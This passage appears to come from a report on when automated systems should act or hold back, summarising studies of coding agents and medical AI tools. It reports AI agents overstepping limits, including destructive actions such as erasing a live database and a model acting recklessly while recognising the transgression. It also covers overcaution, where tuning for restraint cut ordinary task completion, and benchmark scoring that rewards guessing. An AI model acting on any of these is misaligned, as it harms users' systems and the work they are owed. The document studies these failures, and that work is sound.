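Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what makes agents overstep. They wrote 69 tasks involved in keeping software services running, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a server, and worded each one 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

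Agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and framework, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of actions were safe. Only 8.6% were safe when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", because agents usually picked a plausible object and went ahead.

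Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would hit a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Under Horvitz's rule, they should have been far more careful when a shared or live system was at risk. AgentAbstain also found little difference. When agents should have declined a task, they refused 63% of the time if it would change something and 62% if it would only produce a report.

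Agents hardly ever refused outright in the study by Ji and colleagues, but some asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38–45% of runs and DeepSeek v4 in 1.7%. The framework also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 10.5% in OpenCode, another framework, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the framework gives them a specific tool for asking.

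### Rewarding only restraint

An October 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how rewarding agents for stopping, an obvious remedy when they act too readily, can go wrong. They separated three abilities: knowing that a task is impossible or unclear, acting on that knowledge, and holding to a sound judgement when questioned. Their GPT-5.5 agent was the one that recognised most obstacles, but it often failed to stop properly. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed.

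The researchers then left the model unchanged and had software try different versions of the framework around it, keeping whichever scored best. They ran separate searches for customer-service tasks and for tasks at a computer's command line. On the tasks used in the search, rewarding only proper stopping raised the rate of proper stops from 45.3% to 93.8% for command-line tasks and from 42.2% to 60.9% for customer-service tasks. The researchers didn't measure whether the command-line gain carried over to new blocked tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the agent stopped properly in 8 of 32 blocked cases, the same as before the search, and the number of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9. After a second customer-service search, which also rewarded finishing the tasks that could be done, the agent stopped properly in 10 cases and completed 19 ordinary tasks, as many as before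 the search. The two extra stops could easily be chance.

Obstacles that appeared only after work began remained the hardest. No version stopped properly on any of the 11 new customer-service tasks of this kind.

Chen and colleagues asked the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider its judgement about whether a task was possible. On the customer-service tasks, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. A single request to check again may therefore be a simple safeguard, though it did not produce a similar gain on the command-line tasks.

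### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies already have successors. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, some much newer, on 60 pairs of possible and impossible tasks. The researchers ran each model in a simple framework and then in an improved one, which they had developed by repeatedly finding the agent's failures and writing new tasks to target them.

| Model | Held back when it should: simple, improved | Both right: simple, improved |
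|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7%, 91.7% | 70.0%, 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3%, 90.0% | 66.7%, 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.7%, 83.3% | 48.3%, 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0%, 76.7% | 38.3%, 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0%, 83.3% | 48.3%, 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.0%, 60.0% | 33.3%, 41.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's 70% is higher than any score in AgentAbstain, but the tasks are different, so this doesn't prove that newer models are better. Some recent models still have trouble holding back. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, did so in only 40% of the cases where it should have.

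Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to abstain when appropriate raised its rate of correct abstention from 61.7% to 68.3% but lowered its completion of possible tasks from 68.3% to 63.3%. With 60 tasks of each kind, that is four more correct abstentions and three fewer completed tasks. The improved framework, which made the agent check whether it could get around an obstacle, whether its sources agreed, and whether it had permission, raised correct abstention to 83.3% and task completion to 76.7%. Luo and colleagues tuned the framework using only GPT-5.6 Luna, yet it increased correct abstention in all 19 other models, by 15.3 percentage points on average. This is more encouraging than the result from Chen and colleagues, whose improvements on customer-service tasks largely failed to carry over to new tasks. The extra checks roughly doubled the cost of running the typical model.

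Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's study of the model's internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Recognising the problem isn't enough to prevent the action, as was also the case with Sonnet 4.6 on FixedBench.

### Why agents act too readily

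Gloaguen and colleagues think agents edit code they have just found to be correct because of how they were trained. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that contain a real bug, and an agent that changes nothing fails those tasks. Over thousands of them, it would learn that success means producing a patch. This would also explain why a sentence allowing agents to change nothing helps so much. But the researchers didn't train a model on a different mixture of tasks, so this remains a plausible guess.

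AgentAbstain compares model generations and shows that more capable models aren't always better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but got worse at declining. The difference probably comes from how each company develops its models, but the scores can't show which part of that development is responsible.

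Scoring may add to the problem, and the evidence for this is more direct. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) examined BFCL, a widely cited ranking of how well models use tools. In two of its four multi-step categories, the user leaves something out and the model is supposed to ask for it. But the scoring program doesn't score that step, and the simulated user can't answer questions. A model isn't penalized for guessing at that step, but it fails the whole task if it asks twice.

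Liu and Han matched 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions already in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. The average of those two rates, 80.7%, was the best of seven models, but the official score ranked GPT-5.4 sixth on the same tasks. When the researchers added one line telling it not to ask questions, its official scores rose by between 13.5 and 23.5 points, but its decisions did not detectably improve, so a company that wanted a higher rank would have a reason to make its model guess.

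*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive in four well-known benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, programming and mathematics. None of them gives credit for declining to answer, and a developer who uses one for training passes the incentive on to the model. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing raises the expected score even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses four points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The doctors' action threshold is also 80% when the harm is 4 and the benefit is 1. A scoring rule that never penalises a wrong action sets that threshold at zero.

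Training and scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 behaved so differently in Claude Code and OpenHands. So a company that uses agents but doesn't train them can choose a framework that asks before continuing, or enforce the checks of informed abstention, without waiting for a better model.

### How far to trust simulated tasks

Simulations may exaggerate the problem in some ways. Agents in the study by Ji and colleagues had no one to confirm their actions, whereas a real company can require approval for anything that touches a live system. The scoring also allows only one right answer. FixedBench counts every change to working code as a failure, even if the project's maintainers would have welcomed it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may occasionally have taken a defensible action that their scoring didn't credit.

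In other ways, simulations may be too easy. A paired task usually has one obstacle, which the researchers added on purpose, while a real project can have several that nobody has noticed. Language models also wrote many of the tasks and judged many of the answers. Three people reviewed 100 of AgentAbstain's pairs and considered 94–98% of them well designed, but that doesn't make the pairs typical of real work.

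These failures also happen outside the laboratory. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database and backup of a company called PocketOS, although its task reportedly involved only a test system. Such incidents can't show how often agents do this, because nobody reports the cases where an agent leaves a database alone.

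A company can get a more relevant estimate by building a test from its own records. It can give an agent old bug reports, some with the code from before the repair and others with the current code, and count both the missed repairs and the needless edits. If reports of already-fixed bugs are as common in the test as they are in practice, the test will also estimate how many needless patches reviewers should expect.

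## Checking the effects after rollout

A test on old records can't show how people will respond once an analysis runs every day. Radiologists may come to trust its flags too much, doctors may order more follow-up than planned, and new patients may differ from those in the test. Users have to keep measuring the effects of an analysis after rollout to learn whether it helps.

### What to record

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
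|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 inputs | Workload, and sudden changes in the software or the inputs | Whether any flag is right |
| Share of flags confirmed | Whether acting on a flag clears the action threshold | Missed cases, or whether the people checking simply agreed with the software |
| Follow-up steps per flag | The length and cost of cascades | Which steps would have happened anyway |
| Harms of follow-up | Complications and needless treatment | Harms that nobody reports, such as worry |
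| Cases missed | Sensitivity in daily use | Cases that nobody ever diagnoses |
| Outcomes that matter to people, such as deaths or days in hospital | Whether people are better off | The cause of a change, unless there is a comparison group |

The number of flags per 1,000 inputs is the easiest measure to collect and often the first to change. At a base rate of 1%, the example software should flag about 59 of every 1,000 scans. If it starts flagging 90, the condition may have become more common, or a new scanner may be causing false flags. The share of flags that are confirmed helps distinguish these causes. It would rise from 15% to nearly half if the base rate had climbed to about 5%, and fall to 10% if all the extra flags were false.

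Missed cases are much harder to count. At a base rate of 1%, the software leaves 10 cases among 9,415 unflagged scans. An expert who rereads a random 1,000 of those scans will find about one case on average, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. Searching later records for unflagged patients who were since diagnosed usually takes less work, and the MASAI trial did this with interval cancers.

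A company with a coding agent can keep similar records by counting needless patches, the hours reviewers spend on them, and the faults that reach customers.

### Why radiologists stopped rejecting flags

The share confirmed can rise without the software improving. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of an American health system, which introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. Every scan had an indication, because a doctor already suspected a clot.

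In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive flags. That rate fell to 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. When the software found no clot, radiologists disagreed 2–3% of the time throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the flags were good, or may have started deferring to them. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which happened. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags show a real clot. Radiologists who accept 88 flags may have picked exactly the right ones, but if they accepted 88 without checking them, about 11 of those would be false.

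The software flagged 10.7% of scans over the whole period. If that share was steady, accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% should have increased the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by about 1.9 percentage points, whether the newly accepted flags were right or wrong. No such increase is visible, although the monthly rate of diagnoses varies between 7% and 14% and could hide one. The software may also have raised fewer false flags over time, so radiologists had less to reject.

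By the fifth year the median radiologist rejected no flags, but this may not show deference. The median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month, and so saw at most about seven flags a year. If 12% of flags are false, there is about a 40% chance that all seven are correct and a careful reader would have none to reject. The most sceptical 5% of radiologists still rejected about half of the flags they saw.

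Follow-up scans provide little evidence about whether the rejected flags were correct. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, and in 31% of them both the radiologist and the software then saw a clot. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 26 such patients, and some of the clots may have formed between the two scans. A hospital could get a better answer by having experts who can't see the software's output reread a random sample of accepted flags from each year. If radiologists are deferring to the software, the share of accepted flags that turn out to be false will rise over time.

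The software also didn't clearly lead to more diagnoses. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before the rollout and 10.25% after it. Allowing for chance, the difference could be anywhere from about 130 fewer diagnoses to 310 more among the 62,915 later scans. Even a clear increase would not have proved a benefit, because more diagnoses without fewer deaths can be a sign of overdiagnosis.

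According to the study's summary, patient mortality did not change, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% of patients to 5.13%, far more than chance would explain. Deaths within a year barely changed, from 11.71% to 11.84%. The 30-day rise is poor evidence that the software hurt anyone, and the figures can't show that it was safe either, because the later period included the Covid pandemic, the patients were slightly older, and the share of scans from emergency departments had risen from 56% to 75%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered start dates to estimate the software's effect on patients.

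The total number of scans was 16% higher after the rollout than before it, but the earlier period lasted more than seven years and the later one only two to five, so the monthly load grew by much more than 16%. The average time from order to diagnosis stayed close to 3.6 hours, and each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. The software could explain this, but so could changes in staffing. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so the software can't have done much to move urgent scans up the queue.

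### Shorter waits for a clot diagnosis

In a study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, radiologists read 503 scans for suspected clots without Aidoc's software and then 1,023 with it. The software's main purpose was to move urgent scans up the queue. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* gives the results.

| | Without AI | With AI | Clearly more than chance? |
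|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, for scans with a clot | 21.5 minutes | 11.3 minutes | Yes |
| Time to interpret a scan | 27.7 minutes | 31.9 minutes | No |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 98.6% | No |
| Clots missed | 12.3% | 6.1% | No |
| Clinically insignificant clots missed | 33% | 14% | Yes |

RSNA's *AI Tools Can Aid in Identifying Incidental Findings* sums this up as a modest improvement in waits and none in accuracy. That is fair, but the share of clots missed was half as large with AI, and the study was too small to rule out chance. Detection clearly improved only for clots that didn't matter clinically, which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. The study also compared one period with a later one, so other changes between the periods could have affected the waits.

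Other hospitals have had different results. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) cites one study in which reports on scans with clots came 12 minutes sooner with AI, and another in which they came 7 minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The length of the queue probably explains much of the variation. RSNA describes a Dutch study of cancer patients whose routine scans waited days for a reading. Marking the suspicious ones as urgent cut the time to diagnosis to about an hour. A hospital should time its own queue before buying the software, because moving a scan up the queue can't save more time than the scan would have spent waiting.

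### A sepsis alarm for every inpatient

Epic Systems, whose medical records software many American hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis in 2018. It scored patients every 15 minutes, whether or not anyone suspected an infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly tested it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, tested a model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in most of those, doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model caught only 183 patients who had not had timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

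The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Some of the model's apparent accuracy came from doctors' own judgment, because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics therefore raised the patient's score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before a patient's tests or treatment. A hospital that looked only at the share of alerts confirmed would have credited the model with detecting sepsis that its doctors had already recognised.

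Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022 and trains it on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with both set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
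|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, and for the cases it caught, it typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. But the second row understates the workload, because one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Hospitals should count both the patients flagged and the alerts, since nurses have to answer the alerts.

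An alert can also be counted as correct because of the treatment it prompted. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the switch, which suggests that this didn't happen much. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis who were never treated.

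Local training and independent testing are progress, but there is still no evidence on whether the second version saves lives, because the study was not designed to measure deaths. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Scanning whole codebases

Fewer than 5% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate, and the project tried several ways to keep out bad reports produced with AI. According to the software news site LWN, a form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. Google has since paused its reward scheme for open-source software, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* links to a report that the vast majority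 of automated submissions to Google's scheme were invalid.

The vulnerability reports curl receives have since improved, but Stenberg (2026) said in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that many describe a real bug that isn't a security flaw. Others are duplicates, because several people have run the same tools. The newly found flaws also tend to be less serious. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

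Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated highly severe. Reviewing all the findings at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not counting any fixes. By comparison, follow-up on the heart tracings before cataract surgery cost about ten times as much as the test. Contrast sells security products and may have picked a striking case, but 30 minutes is short by curl's standards.

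Whoever runs an AI scan can sort the findings before sending them to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the companies forwarded no more than 5%. This spares volunteers much work, but the pilot should also be judged by how many of the 99 reports lead to a fix. Most projects have no such help. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their greatest concern.

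The benefits are large too. Even before the reports improved, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted ones that had led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. His October talk lists 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, and 127 security flaws fixed in Chrome, up from 30. He doesn't separate out the flaws AI found, but he points out that all of the flaws already existed.

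Maintainers also have a reason to search that doctors don't, because an attacker can scan the same code with the same tools and exploit a flaw that might otherwise have stayed harmless. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, makes this point in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He argues that finding possible flaws is now easy for everyone, and that the hard part is working out which are real. If so, an outside report is worth little more than the output of a scan the maintainers could run themselves.

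This supports blanket analysis by the project itself. Maintainers who run their own scan can start with the code that handles passwords or untrusted data and pause when the reviewers have enough to do, but they can't pause the reports other people send. Stenberg's talk charts several useful measures, including the time between reports and the shares of reports that are worthless, ordinary bugs or confirmed vulnerabilities. A project should also track the severity of each flaw and the hours spent on it. These measures don't show how many attacks the fixes prevented.

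### Rolling out so that the effect can be known

The hospitals in the embolism study had data on almost 85,000 patients but still can't tell how the software affected death rates, because so much else changed at the same time. A rollout that makes the software's effect easier to separate from other changes costs little more if the hospital plans it before switching the software on.

A rollout can begin with a silent run, in which the software analyses every scan for a few weeks but shows nobody the results. The hospital can then count the flags and, once the patients' diagnoses are known, work out what share were right, before the flags can influence anyone. Someone should still check the most urgent flags, because a hospital shouldn't leave a suspected clot unread.

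Next, the hospital can randomly assign the analysis by patient, clinician or site. Assigning it by patient requires the fewest patients, but a radiologist who learns something from the flagged scans may read the others differently. Assigning it by clinician, as Penda Health did in Nairobi, reduces that problem. Assigning it by site nearly removes the problem, but sites differ so much that the comparison requires many more patients.

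If every site is going to get the software, the order can be random. Suppose a health system has eight sites and randomly picks two to start each quarter. In the second quarter, it can compare four sites that have the software with four that don't, during the same months. A pandemic or a bad flu season would then affect both groups. The embolism software also had a staggered start, but the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all began within two weeks in 2019, so only the smaller sites were left for comparison when Covid arrived.

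The waiting period must be long enough for the outcome to appear. One quarter is enough for deaths within 30 days, but far too short for deaths from a slow cancer. Once the last site has started, no comparison group remains.

The number of patients also limits what a hospital can learn. If the eight sites had assigned their 84,640 patients at random, one by one, they could have reliably detected a fall in 30-day deaths from 4.3% to 3.9%, but not a much smaller one. A single hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect a change of that size. It can pool its data with other hospitals. It can also measure something the analysis affects more directly, such as the time until a patient with a clot gets treatment, though this won't show whether more patients survive.

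An open-source foundation could do something similar by choosing at random which of its projects to scan first. It could then compare how many serious flaws outsiders report in the scanned and unscanned projects over the following year.

### A stopping rule with numbers

Before the first flag arrives, a hospital should decide what results would make it stop using the software, because afterwards the people who chose it will find it easy to respond to a bad result by arguing that they need more data.

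Suppose a hospital expects a base rate of 5%, so that 49% of the example software's flags should be right. Its action threshold is 20%, and it adopts this rule: *once follow-up is complete for the first 100 flags, switch the software off if 20 or fewer were right.*

| True share of flags that are right | Chance that the rule stops the software |
|---|---|
| 15%, because the base rate is really 1% | 93% |
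| 20%, the break-even point | 56% |
| 30% | 2% |
| 49%, as the hospital expects | Almost 0% |

The rule works quickly because the software will produce 100 flags from about 1,080 scans at a base rate of 5%, or from about 1,710 at 1%. The rule is unreliable only near 20%, which matters little because stopping and continuing are about equally good there.

The hospital should decide in advance who judges whether a flag was right, preferably someone who hasn't seen the software's output. It should also decide how to count patients who never come back, because leaving them out could make the software look much better or worse than it is. Finally, it should fix the number of checks. If 30% of flags are right, applying the rule to five successive batches of 100 instead of one raises the chance of stopping useful software by bad luck from 2% to 8%.

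Harm needs its own limit because the follow-up can be more dangerous than expected even when enough of the flags are correct. If the hospital expects one serious complication per 100 biopsies, it could pause if a fourth occurs within the first 100. The chance of reaching that limit is about 2% if the expected rate is correct and about 74% if the true rate is 5%.

Neither limit would catch software that mostly finds harmless disease, because those flags count as correct and the biopsies may cause no complications. To catch this, the hospital needs the comparison group and a deadline. It could decide to switch the software off after two years unless patients who had the analysis have done better than the comparison group on an outcome named at the start. If two years is too short to measure that outcome, the hospital should run the analysis only as part of a longer trial.
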